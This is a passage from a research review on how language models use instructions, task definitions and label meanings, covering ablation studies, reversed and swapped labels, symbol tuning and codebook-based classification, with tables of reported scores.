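That is strong evidence that the models failed to follow instructions, but it doesn't show why. The human participants also answered control questions that tested whether they could do the other tasks. The models were compared only on the test items, so some of their failures could be due to an inability to do those tasks. Habit is an obvious explanation for Flan-T5, because its training included entailment. It is a less obvious one for T0++, which was never trained on entailment, though it may have picked up a more general habit of checking claims against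 passages.

### Newer models

The meaning of an instruction seems to affect larger models more than smaller ones. *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024) compared the effects of adding relevant instructions or strings of random words to prompts that contained demonstrations. GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, improved by an average of 12.5% on classification with either addition. Llama-2-70B, a much larger model, improved by 18.5% with relevant instructions but only 0.1% with random words.

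Irrelevant text can help a model, at least if someone searches for the right text. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts about personas, rituals and tone, and filtered out any that contained words related to the task. They tested the rest on training questions, had the model vary the best ones over three rounds, and chose the final prompt using a separate set of questions. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a tool that optimizes prompts for the specific task and at most 60.1% for any of seven well-known general-purpose prompts.

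The user's question still stated the task, and the irrelevant prompts still told the model to answer it, so this result is less like the zoning result than it sounds. The general-purpose prompts may also have hurt performance. With one of them, Qwen3.5-27B solved 54% of a set of grade-school math problems, which is surprisingly low for a 2026 model of that size.

Batorski and colleagues could make models choose wrong answers with prompts that didn't contain an instruction to do so. These prompts were usually more effective than the direct command "Pick the most incorrect answer". But the researchers got them by asking for themes of misdirection, so the wording was still somewhat related to the goal.

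No one appears to have published a repeat of the misleading entailment template tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is probably Farajidizaji and Raina's reversed instructions, which the smallest Qwen3.5 model usually ignored and the largest usually followed. But reversed instructions name the usual task and tell the model to answer incorrectly, while a misleading template such as "Is this grammatically correct?" gives no warning that the pair of texts looks like a different task.

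Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, told models to translate, proofread or rewrite a text that itself contained a question or a request. GPT-4o handled most math problems correctly, for example by translating them without solving them. When the text was a long passage with a question at the end, it usually answered the question, and it followed the actual instruction in at most 7% of cases. GPT-4o also did worse as passages got longer, following the instruction to translate 31% of the time with passages of about 360 tokens but only 2% with passages of about 3,000. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

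Reasoning before answering seems to help a model override its habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 instructions in English and Chinese that go against common training conventions, including requests for deliberately wrong answers. On the English requests for wrong answers, Qwen3-235B scored 58% with reasoning and 22% without it. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 75%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0%. DeepSeek's model probably failed because of a habit of answering correctly, rather than an inability to understand the requests.

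## Which parts of an instruction do models use?

Swapping in a wrong instruction tests the wording as a whole, so to find out which sentences a model uses, researchers have to remove one kind of content from a real definition and measure what changes. Yin and colleagues ran a series of these experiments, called ablations, on the English definitions in NIv2. No later study seems as detailed, although their largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

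### Eight types of content

Yin and colleagues first sorted the text by whether it concerned the input, the action or the output. For inputs and outputs they separated the main description from further details, and they gave the labels of classification tasks two types of their own:

| Type | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input content | Main description of the input | "a context and a verb separated with a newline character" (task 383) |
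| Additional input content | Further details of the input | A warning that some story summaries contain actors' names |
| Action content | What to do | "answer if the given verb is a negation or not" (task 383) |
| Input mention | A reference to the input within the action | "the given verb" (task 383) |
| Output content | Main description of the output | "a short title", in a task about documents |
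| Additional output content | Further details of the output | A demand that the title convey the document's main idea |
| Label list | The allowed answers | "Yes" and "No" (task 383) |
| Label definition | When each label applies | Yes for a negation, No otherwise (task 383) |

Task 383 has five of these types, but the sentence that explains what counts as a negation is hard to classify. It helps determine when Yes applies, so it could be part of the label definition, but it could also be an additional detail about the verb. Yin and colleagues left it out of their condensed version of the task, so they probably classed it as additional. If so, the experiment that removes "additional" content removes the sentence that a reader of task 383 needs most.

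Three authors settled on the types by working through 50 definitions, and then each annotated the same 150. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.91 overall, ranging from 0.83 for output content to 1.0 for input mentions. They divided up the rest of the 876 definitions, with one person annotating each, and one author then checked all the annotations and fixed obvious errors.

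The annotators mostly marked whole sentences, so some removals delete more than their names suggest. In task 383, the words "Yes" and "No" appear only in the sentence that says when to use them, so deleting the label definition deletes the label list as well.

### Removing one type at a time

NIv2 has no official validation set, so Yin and colleagues set aside 76 training tasks, roughly half of them classification. To test a type of content, they deleted it from every definition, trained a new model on the remaining tasks, and tested it on the 76 with the same content missing. Every prompt also contained two demonstrations, and each score is an average over three training runs.

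They retrained the model each time, so a small drop in performance shows only that a model can learn to manage without that type of content. Kung and Peng's results have the same limitation.

Three other conditions help to interpret the scores. One gives the model only the demonstrations, with no definition. Another gives it the full definition with the words in random order. The last replaces the definition with metadata, a short form that states the task's category, type of reasoning and domain, followed by the label list or, for generation tasks, "generate free text". These are the Rouge-L scores for the two T5 models:

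| Definition | T5-Large: overall | T5-Large: classification | T5-Large: generation | T5-XL: overall | T5-XL: classification | T5-XL: generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 47.55 | 60.20 | 38.34 | 53.63 | 70.82 | 41.17 |
| None | 43.56 | 53.52 | 36.45 | 44.26 | 55.64 | 35.99 |
| Words shuffled | 45.25 | 57.17 | 36.59 | 48.57 | 64.10 | 37.26 |
| Metadata only | 46.79 | 59.27 | 37.71 | 53.21 | 73.43 | 39.24 |
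| Without additional details | 48.04 | 62.01 | 37.89 | 52.16 | 66.70 | 40.60 |
| Without label information | 43.58 | 55.14 | 35.17 | 43.85 | 55.30 | 35.53 |
| Without input descriptions | 50.01 | 64.69 | 39.33 | 51.61 | 64.94 | 41.92 |

Label information matters far more than anything else in the table. It makes up only a fifth of the text, but without it T5-XL did slightly worse than with no definition. Deleting all descriptions of the output, two-thirds of the text, did not lower the score further (43.98). The remaining sentences, mostly about the input and the action, apparently added nothing to what the model could get from two demonstrations. Whether the label list or the label definition matters more depends on whether the model saw the same labels in training.

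Removing label information also lowered scores on generation tasks, even though their definitions contain no labels and were left intact. T5-XL's generation score fell from 41.17 to 35.53, about the same as with no definition, and the two smaller models also lost everything they had gained from definitions on these tasks. Yin and colleagues find this counter-intuitive and don't explain it. Perhaps the models learned to ignore definitions in general because so many had become useless. If so, part of the drop without label information occurs because the models stopped using definitions, and the table overstates how much the labels themselves contribute.

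Full definitions may also give a model little reason to learn that habit. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, point out that the answer in a training example often fits several instructions equally well. A factual answer, for instance, might suit both "answer the question" and "summarize the passage". To measure this, they had a model write four other instructions for the same input without seeing the answer, and then compared how probable the answer was under each:

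task specificity = log [ P(answer | real instruction, input) ÷ average P(answer | other instruction, input) ]

A score near zero means the real instruction had little effect on the answer. For models of about a billion parameters, training on the examples with the highest scores improved benchmark results when the training budget was small. But the benchmarks were general tests such as MMLU, so the gains don't show that the models relied more on their instructions.

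### What shuffled words and metadata can do

With two demonstrations in the prompt, adding the full definition raised T5-XL's score by 9.4 points, and adding the same words in random order raised it by 4.3. The words alone, without grammar, therefore gave nearly half the benefit. The share was larger for classification (56%) than for generation (25%), which makes sense if a classification task mainly needs a few key words. A person could probably also guess task 383 from its shuffled words, which include "verb", "negation", "Yes" and "No", so this result shows a less clear difference between models and people than it first appears to.

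T5-XL did almost as well with a four-field metadata form as with the full definition, scoring higher on classification and lower on generation. Yin and colleagues conclude that writing full definitions may not always be worth the effort.

That may be so, but a category such as "spam classification" or "fact verification" itself describes the task, and the form includes the label list, so the model still had a short description of the task. The validation tasks also came from the training pool, so some may share a category with training tasks. The model could then have used the category name to recognize a familiar kind of task, which wouldn't work for a new kind.

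### Are input descriptions unnecessary?

Yin and colleagues say that input descriptions are unnecessary, and T5-Large scored 2.5 points higher without them. T5-XL scored 2 points lower overall. Its generation score rose slightly, from 41.17 to 41.92, but its classification score fell from 70.82 to 64.94. Overall scores in the paper's final experiments had standard deviations of at most 0.4 points between training runs. Classification scores alone probably vary more, but a drop of almost 6 points is still unlikely to be chance. The claim therefore fails for classification with T5-XL, the largest model. The results better fit a more cautious statement in the paper's introduction, that larger models tend to make more use of input descriptions.

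The experiment also removed less than its name suggests, because it left input mentions in place. In task 383, the model would lose the statement that it gets a passage and a verb, but it would still have the words "the given verb" and the passage and verb themselves.

The pattern is similar for additional details, which make up 44% of the text. Without them, T5-Large did slightly better, while T5-XL lost 1.5 points overall and 4.1 on classification. The smaller differences aren't very reliable, though. Removing only the input details lowered T5-XL's score by 1.7 points and removing only the output details lowered it by 2.3, so either removal alone did more harm than both together.

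Yin and colleagues take the results for T5-XL as a sign that larger models use definitions more fully, which they call an emergent ability, meaning one that appears only in large models. The gain from adding the full definition to the demonstrations did grow with model size, from 1.5 points for BART-Large to 4.0 for T5-Large and 9.4 for T5-XL. But three models, only two of them from the same family, are too few to tell whether the ability appears at some size or grows steadily. Yin and colleagues also expected some of their conclusions to change with stronger models.

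### Cutting a definition down phrase by phrase

To see what a model trained on full definitions depends on, Yin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that shortens the definition after training:

1. Train the model on full definitions, then record its score on 100 examples of a new task.
2. Use a parser to turn the definition into a tree, with whole sentences near the top, phrases below them and single words at the bottom.
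3. Start at the top. Delete one branch and run the model on the same 100 examples.
4. If the score is at least as high as with the full definition, keep the deletion. If it is lower, put the branch back.
5. Work down the tree level by level, trying smaller and smaller pieces.
6. Test the shortened definition on 100 other examples of the same task.

In task 383, the algorithm might first delete the whole opening sentence. If that lowered the score, it would restore the sentence and later try deleting only the words about the newline. Yin and colleagues also tried deleting one word at a time without a tree, but found this either less efficient or slightly worse on the new examples.

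All three models did better with the shortened definitions:

| Model | Share of definition kept | Rouge-L before | Rouge-L after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART-Large | 52% | 40.7 | 41.9 |
| T5-Large | 34% | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| T5-XL | 41% | 50.3 | 53.1 |

Most of the shortened definitions were fragments that no one would write. They kept 80% of the label definitions and 66% of the output content, but only 52% of the action content and about 33% of the input content. The remaining action content often lacked its main verb. Generation tasks lost more of their text than classification tasks. In some label lists, removing some of the labels did not lower the score.

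The ranking agrees with the retraining experiments, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Here the model had no chance to adapt to shorter definitions, so the deleted words were evidently unnecessary, at least for these examples.

Yin and colleagues go further and conclude that the models only partially understand the definitions. The higher scores only weakly support this. The algorithm tries many versions of each definition and uses 100 examples with known answers to choose among them, so it also selects wording that happens to suit the model. Testing on new examples shows that the gain is real for that task, but not that the deleted words had confused the model. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) found something similar with demonstrations. Its search cut clear demonstrations down to apparent gibberish, which often worked better than the originals and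 on several tasks matched or beat the best automatic tools for improving prompts.

The rule for keeping a deletion also favors short definitions, because it removes anything that makes no difference. The published pseudocode, read literally, tests each deletion with the rest of the definition intact, whereas the paper's text describes cumulative deletions. If two phrases contain the same information, the literal version would delete both, because removing either one alone makes no difference.

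### Unneeded or unread?

A model may do equally well without a sentence because it ignored or misread the sentence, or because it could get the same information elsewhere. In task 383, one sentence states that the input consists of a passage and a verb. The prompt already shows this, since it contains the passage and the verb, along with two solved cases in the same layout. A person who can read the sentence could do without it too, so equal performance without it doesn't show that a model can't read it.

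This explains much of the ranking. The input is always in the prompt, so its description is the most redundant part, and two demonstrations often make the action clear as well. But two demonstrations can't show the boundary between two labels, and if both have the answer Yes, they don't show that No is allowed. Redundancy may also explain why the shortened definitions kept more of the additional input details (47%) than of the main input descriptions. It is clear from the input that it is a summary of a story, but it may not be clear that some of the names belong to actors.

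To test for redundancy, one has to remove the other source of information as well. With four versions of a prompt, one can work out what a task description is worth in two situations:

value alongside demonstrations = score with both − score with demonstrations only

value on its own = score with description only − score with neither

If the value is near zero with demonstrations and large without them, the model can use the description but doesn't need it when it has demonstrations. If the value is near zero in both cases, the model either doesn't use the description or can get the information from elsewhere in the prompt.

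Yin and colleagues always included the demonstrations, so they measured only the first value. Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2026), in *The Brittle Compass*, tested all four versions with OpenAI models on Slovak sentences about migration. The task was apparently to decide whether a sentence concerned Slovakia. They scored the answers with macro F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and counts every label equally. Here it runs from 0 to 100:

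| Model | Both | Examples only | Description only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.3 | 91.1 | 97.3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 73.1 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.3 | 73.7 | 97.3 | 22.8 |

Adding the task description raised GPT-4.1's score by 1.3 points when the prompt already included examples and by 65 points when it didn't. Someone who ran only the first comparison might wrongly conclude that GPT-4.1 barely uses task descriptions. Harvan and colleagues conclude that the description is essential and the examples are optional, but for the two largest models either one was enough.

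These are single runs on one easy task, and models given neither source may not have known what form of answer to give. Still, the differences are too large for those problems to explain the pattern.

The table also complicates the idea that larger models use more of a definition. GPT-4o mini lost 24 points when only the description was missing, while GPT-4o lost 1.4, presumably because the larger model was better at working out the task from the examples. So size has opposite effects on this kind of experiment, because a larger model may get more out of a description but can also manage better without one.

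*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern on a harder task, in which Llama-3.3-70B sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. Adding a codebook that defines each category to a list of label names raised the weighted F1 from 59.1 to 70.4. With 20 demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the report being sorted, the model scored 80.5 without the codebook and 80.6 with it.

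Even within a description, removing one piece at a time can mislead. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested a five-part prompt that helps a model filter out false alarms from a security scanner. Deleting any one of three parts raised the share of false alarms the model caught from 47.6% to 52.4%, so each part looked harmful. Deleting all three together lowered the share to 33.3%. The percentages would fit a set of only 21 false alarms, in which case the 4.8-point rise is a single alarm. The example is therefore better as a warning about method than as evidence about those three parts.

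### Making the instruction indispensable

A more direct test is to write a task that nobody could do without the instruction. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) does this with demonstrations that fit two different tasks. For example, if a sentence about a worm in a meadow is labelled X and one about a researcher in a museum is labelled Y, X could mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it is set outdoors. A sentence about a bear in a museum would be X under the first rule and Y under the second, so the correct label depends on the instruction.

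When the instruction withheld the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they should. When it named the category, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks, and two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close. The other models, including T0++ and the full-size GPT-3 without feedback training, did relatively poorly. Redundancy can't explain those failures, because the category appeared nowhere else in the prompt. So the early models probably did neglect instructions, even if ablations with informative demonstrations are a poor way to show it.

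One of the six tasks was about negation. People scored 100% on it even when the instruction left out the category, perhaps because a "not" is so noticeable that they assumed the task was about it.

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes a similar test for a single clause of a definition. The test adds a note to a category in the codebook on violence in Pakistan, saying that the category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant. No model could guess this rule from the category's name or from general knowledge. The test also adds a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present, and to pass it must answer correctly with both, either one alone, and neither.

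Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly. Both were good at matching a definition copied from the codebook to its label, so they could find text in the prompt, but they often failed to apply it. However, they also misclassified many ordinary reports, and passing required four right answers, so some of the failures probably had nothing to do with the elephant rule.

Researchers can also test which parts a model uses by making two parts of the prompt contradict each other. Mishra and colleagues gave every definition the label of a different category and left the demonstrations unchanged. Mistral-7B's answers then almost never matched the new definitions, with average F1 scores of 2.1 to 2.5 across three datasets. When they relabeled the same demonstrations to agree with the new definitions, the scores rose to between 48.5 and 70.4.

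The model clearly followed the demonstrations over the definitions, but it may still have made some use of the definitions. People can also trust solved cases over an instruction, as some participants in Webson and colleagues' pilot did. In a version of the experiment that swapped only one pair of labels in the demonstrations, adding the correct codebook improved the results in five of six comparisons, though by less than 5 points. Ambiguous demonstrations are a fairer test than contradictory ones of whether a model can use a definition at all.

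### How much a description is worth in demonstrations

If demonstrations can stand in for a description, one can express the value of the description as a number of demonstrations. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, define it this way:

value after n demonstrations = n* − n

Here n* is the number of demonstrations needed without the description to reduce the error as much as n demonstrations do with it. If a description and 5 demonstrations work as well as 15 demonstrations alone, the description is worth 10 demonstrations.

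They worked out this value for a simple mathematical task in which the model must find d hidden numbers. Each demonstration gives a noisy weighted sum of the numbers, and the description gives an estimate of each number with precision c, where a higher c means a smaller likely error. For an ideal statistical reader who otherwise knows little about the numbers, a reliable description is worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations if the reader hasn't seen any yet. With 5 hidden numbers and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations at first and 103 after the reader has seen 100.

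A description that covers only part of the task can become more useful as demonstrations are added. One that estimates only three of the five numbers is worth about 3 demonstrations at first and 44 after 100 demonstrations. At first, the two missing numbers cause nearly all the error, so knowing the other three precisely hardly helps. The precise estimates become valuable once demonstrations have narrowed down the missing numbers. Because demonstrations can raise or lower the value of part of a description, an ablation with two demonstrations in every prompt measures that value only for that number of demonstrations.

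Nguyen and colleagues also gave this task to pretrained language models and stated the precision of the estimates in the prompt. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model made far less use of a highly precise description than the ideal reader would. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal. Estimating hidden numbers is very different from reading a definition like the one in task 383, but the result suggests that models fail to use precise descriptions partly because of how they arrive at their answers.

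### Ablations on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the eight-type ablation on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies remove larger blocks of text or use small models, but they find that details can matter a lot.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could classify what one political actor did to another in news reports. With 15 categories, the average macro F1 was 45.7 with label names alone, 57.4 with short definitions, and 63.3 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. With only two categories, cooperation and conflict, it was already 89.3 with label names alone and rose to 91.4 with the fullest codebook. The meaning of "conflict" is easy to guess, but the finer categories depend on conventions that only the codebook contains. For example, a hunger strike counts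 as a threat if the person has only announced it, as a protest if it is under way, and as yielding once it ends.

This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that additional details hardly matter, but the tasks are different. T5-XL also lost more on classification than on generation when the details were missing. The codebooks in He and colleagues' study contain information that a model can't get from the input, but the models used it erratically. Reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2% of the answers in a sample of 312, although every label and definition stayed the same.

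Descriptions of the output still matter in newer prompts. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) improved prompts automatically, then removed or reverted one segment at a time. On one benchmark, TEval, removing the response format lowered the score by 8.4 points, more than any other change. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, restoring the original task description lowered the score most, by 6.4 points, while removing the role assigned to the model raised it by 2.1.

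If you ask a model which part of its prompt affected its answer, the reply may be wrong. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compared models' predictions about their own behavior with their actual behavior. In one task, models had to pick the part of the prompt whose removal would change their output most. The models did better than a simple baseline on many tasks but made systematic mistakes. In one example, a short misleading statement in a math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, yet both models predicted that it would make no difference.

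## Do models go by a label's definition or by its name?

In an ordinary instruction, a label's name and its definition point to the same answer, so a model can get by with either. Yin and colleagues found a first sign of when it needs which. They split the classification tasks from their ablation by whether the same set of label words also appeared in a training task. They then measured how the score changed, in Rouge-L points, without the label list and without the label definitions:

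| Label words | Without the label list | Without the label definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen in training | +0.12 | −13.21 |
| Not seen in training | −15.85 | −6.09 |

A model that has often answered Yes or No can produce those words without a list, but the words alone don't show what they mean in a new task. Yes marks a negation in task 383 and an entailment elsewhere. Yin and colleagues suggest that the label definition helps the model tell these uses apart. When the label words are unfamiliar, the model more urgently needs a list of them. Once it has the list, the words themselves may convey much of their meaning, as "Text one" and "Text two" do in a task about which text is simpler.

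The two deletions overlap, as they do in task 383. The overlap can't explain the 13-point loss on familiar labels, because deleting the names alone caused no loss there. It could explain part of the 6-point loss on unfamiliar labels. Only about 38 of the set-aside tasks were classification tasks, so each row is an average over a fairly small group.

So models do use definitions to choose among the meanings a familiar word had in training. To test whether a definition can also override the word's usual meaning, researchers have to pair the word with a definition that conflicts with that meaning.

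### Instructions that reverse the label words

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, did this by changing which word the model had to output for each label. For a positive movie review, the natural words were "positive", "1" and "yes". The neutral ones, such as "foo" or "lake", were unrelated to the task. The reversed ones were "negative", "0" and "no". The prompts contained no demonstrations, but the instruction stated which word to use for each label. Webson and Pavlick's instructions had not stated this when yes and no were reversed.

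The strongest OpenAI models of the time did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones, so they could apply label meanings they had just read. With reversed words, ChatGPT averaged 11.8 points lower than with natural ones across nine two-label datasets, and GPT-4 averaged 15.7 points lower, while Flan-T5 and Meta's OPT-IML scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The hardest version swapped the dataset's own label names, such as "positive" and "negative", and even GPT-4 averaged about 50% on it.

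That average combines two very different results. On movie reviews, swapping the names lowered GPT-4's score by only 5 points and raised ChatGPT's by one. On SICK, an entailment dataset, GPT-4 lost 99 points and ChatGPT lost 96. A model that couldn't judge entailment would score about 50%, so scores near zero suggest that the models judged almost every pair correctly but wrote the usual label instead of the swapped one. Li and colleagues think the scores fell because entailment takes more reasoning. Telling the models to think step by step helped a great deal on the entailment datasets, but across all nine datasets GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower than it did with natural names.

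These were the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. In Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment, the largest Qwen3.5 model almost always reversed the sentiment of a text when told to. But GPT-4 could already do that in 2023, so the newer result doesn't show that current models can also swap "entailment" and "contradiction".

Some evidence from inside models suggests that they find the answer and choose the word for it in separate steps. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, ran a model on two prompts, one with demonstrations labeled "true" and "false" and one with "cat" in place of "true" and "dog" in place of "false". They picked cases where the first run would end in "true" and the second in "dog", then copied the model's internal state at the last token, at a single layer, from the first run into the second. If the model finds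 the answer before it chooses the word, the second run should now output "cat", which is the second prompt's word for the first prompt's answer.

In Gemma-7B, an open Google model, copying the state at layers 18 to 20 produced the predicted word at least 70% of the time in nearly every setting. Copying at earlier layers mostly left the output as "dog", and copying at later layers increasingly produced "true". Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. The experiment makes it more plausible that GPT-4 failed on SICK at the second step. It doesn't prove this, because Tao and colleagues used models without instruction tuning, gave them demonstrations instead of instructions, and mostly tested settings where the model did well.

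### Reversed labels in demonstrations

A prompt can also reverse labels without an explicit instruction, by showing demonstrations with the wrong labels. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) used prompts with 16 demonstrations per label and reversed the labels on a growing share of them. It still scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the reversed demonstrations would score below 50%.

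OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct demonstrations to 22.5% when all of them were reversed, measured against the original labels, so it mostly adopted the new meanings. GPT-3 fell only to about 50%. PaLM, a large Google model, went as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never fell below chance. Instruction tuning had made the model less able to set aside a word's usual meaning but better at learning new words. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points.

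One plausible reason is that the training prompts always used label words in their natural sense, so training did little to teach the model to use them differently. But instruction tuning doesn't always have this result, since OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models never learn reversed labels, with a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate has to be zero in a two-label task, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, and no answer can match both. The share of answers that matched the reversed labels is more informative. It was 52% to 53% on two sentiment datasets, so the models were roughly guessing.

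Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to train the habit away. They took Flan-PaLM and trained it further on 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. The model could then learn what a label meant only from the demonstrations. They tested it on eleven other tasks, with four demonstrations per label. These are the accuracies, in percent, when the prompt had either natural label names or an instruction, but not both:

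| Flan-PaLM size (parameters) | Names only: before | Names only: after | Instruction only: before | Instruction only: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 61.6 | 54.3 | 42.4 | 58.2 |
| 62 billion | 70.0 | 70.8 | 57.0 | 71.4 |
| 540 billion | 77.4 | 78.8 | 70.7 | 80.0 |

Before symbol tuning, every model did better with familiar label names and no instruction than with arbitrary names and an instruction. With arbitrary names and an instruction, the smallest model scored 42.4%, the same as guessing, despite the demonstrations. Symbol tuning largely removed the difference, though it somewhat lowered the smallest model's accuracy with familiar names.

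Symbol tuning also raised the score on demonstrations with reversed labels by 26.5 to 34 points, but the models still did no better than guessing on average. It therefore weakened the old meanings more than it taught the models to apply new ones. It isn't a remedy for neglected definitions, because the training prompts didn't contain any. The gains on prompts with an instruction may have come mostly from better use of the demonstrations.

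### Labels that mean nothing

The models that Lim and Lim tested were, on average, only about half as accurate on MMLU when the answer options were labeled with Roman numerals as when they were labeled with ordinary numbers. Option labels have no everyday meaning for a definition to override, so a model that treats them as mere names should do equally well with any set of symbols.

The scoring explains a lot of this. Lim and Lim accepted only the exact symbol of the correct option, so a model that answered "2" when it should have answered "II" got nothing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, they also counted how often answers fell within the allowed set:

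| Option labels | Answers in the allowed set (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy ÷ share allowed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 98.81 | 35.50 | 36 |
| Letters | 51.22 | 22.33 | 44 |
| Roman numerals | 44.12 | 20.17 | 46 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often an allowed answer was right. It shows no sign that letters or Roman numerals made the questions harder, but the estimates for them may be too high, because the models that reliably answered in letters were probably the better ones.

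Many of the disallowed answers were ordinary numbers. When Lim and Lim counted those as acceptable, the number of models with more than 80% acceptable answers rose from 7 to 13. Adding three demonstrations in the requested format didn't significantly help.

The effect also varies widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.60% on MMLU with numbers and 8.40% with Roman numerals, on a 5% sample of the questions. OLMo-2-32B, which is less than half that size, scored between 71% and 73% with all three sets of symbols. Results from these compressed open models are weak evidence about leading ones, but they show that a strong habit about the form of an answer can override even an instruction as simple as "Respond with only the letter".

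### Swapped and corrupted definitions

The instructions discussed so far assigned new words to labels without defining the labels. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) varied the definitions themselves. They used four datasets: e-SNLI, whose labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction; WellXplain, which sorts mental-health posts by aspect of well-being; HateXplain, which separates hate speech, offensive posts and normal posts; and WiCE, which tests fact-checking.

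To swap definitions, they kept the label names in place and tried every wrong arrangement. With three labels there are six arrangements, of which five are wrong. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance. They treat an answer that follows a swapped definition as a misclassification, so the scores evidently compare answers with the original labels:

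| Model | e-SNLI: correct | e-SNLI: swapped | WellXplain: correct | WellXplain: swapped | HateXplain: correct | HateXplain: swapped | WiCE: correct | WiCE: swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
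| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

It helps to work out what a perfectly obedient model would score on e-SNLI. Suppose the three labels are equally common, as they were in GPT-4's test sample. Three of the wrong arrangements exchange two definitions and leave one in place. The obedient model then matches the original label a third of the time, which is chance, so it scores 0. The other two arrangements move all three definitions, so it never matches and scores −0.5:

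average = (3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5)) ÷ 5 = −0.2

GPT-4 averaged 0.74. On this dataset it overwhelmingly kept its own sense of "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", whatever the prompt said they meant.

Mohammadi and colleagues write in their introduction that models rely heavily on the definitions they are given, but in their abstract that models often fall back on prior knowledge. The e-SNLI results clearly support the abstract. The results for GPT-4 and Phi-3 on the two specialized datasets give the introduction more support, since swapping the definitions lowered their scores by between a third and 70%. But a lower score could mean that a model followed the new definitions or that they merely disrupted its labeling, and we can't tell which from the averages. We can learn almost nothing from the comparison where the score was already close to zero with correct definitions, as it was for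 Mistral-7B on HateXplain.

The results for corrupted definitions are just as uneven. One set was plainly wrong, for example defining a contradiction as a hypothesis that must be true if the premise is. On e-SNLI, this reduced LLaMA-3's score from 0.36 to 0.08, hardly affected Phi-3, and led GPT-4 to decline to answer. Another set was only slightly wrong, for example defining an entailment as a hypothesis that is possibly true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both these definitions and the correct ones. A model that applied the looser definition would have labeled many neutral pairs as entailments, so GPT-4 probably relied little on it.

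For e-SNLI, all four models did better without definitions than with the experts' definitions. The terms are standard in language research, so the models presumably knew them already. Definitions were more useful for the specialized datasets, but not always. LLaMA-3's score on WellXplain fell from 0.29 without definitions to 0.16 with the experts' definitions.

All four models scored higher on WellXplain with definitions they had written than with the experts' definitions, with GPT-4 scoring 0.55 against 0.46. The comparison isn't fair to the experts, though, because the models wrote new definitions for each post after seeing the most similar training examples for every label. Those definitions could include information from the examples that the experts' fixed text couldn't.

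Small differences in this study deserve little weight. Swapping the definitions changed Mistral-7B's score on e-SNLI by only 0.03, but its score with correct expert definitions was 0.51, 0.40 and 0.32 in three different experiments.

### When a codebook redefines an everyday word

No one would seriously define "contradiction" as entailment, but social scientists routinely give ordinary words special definitions. They write codebooks so that different people classify texts the same way, and two codebooks can define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while CAMEO, a codebook for international events, excludes them. A model that goes by the label's name would apply the same idea of a protest with both codebooks.

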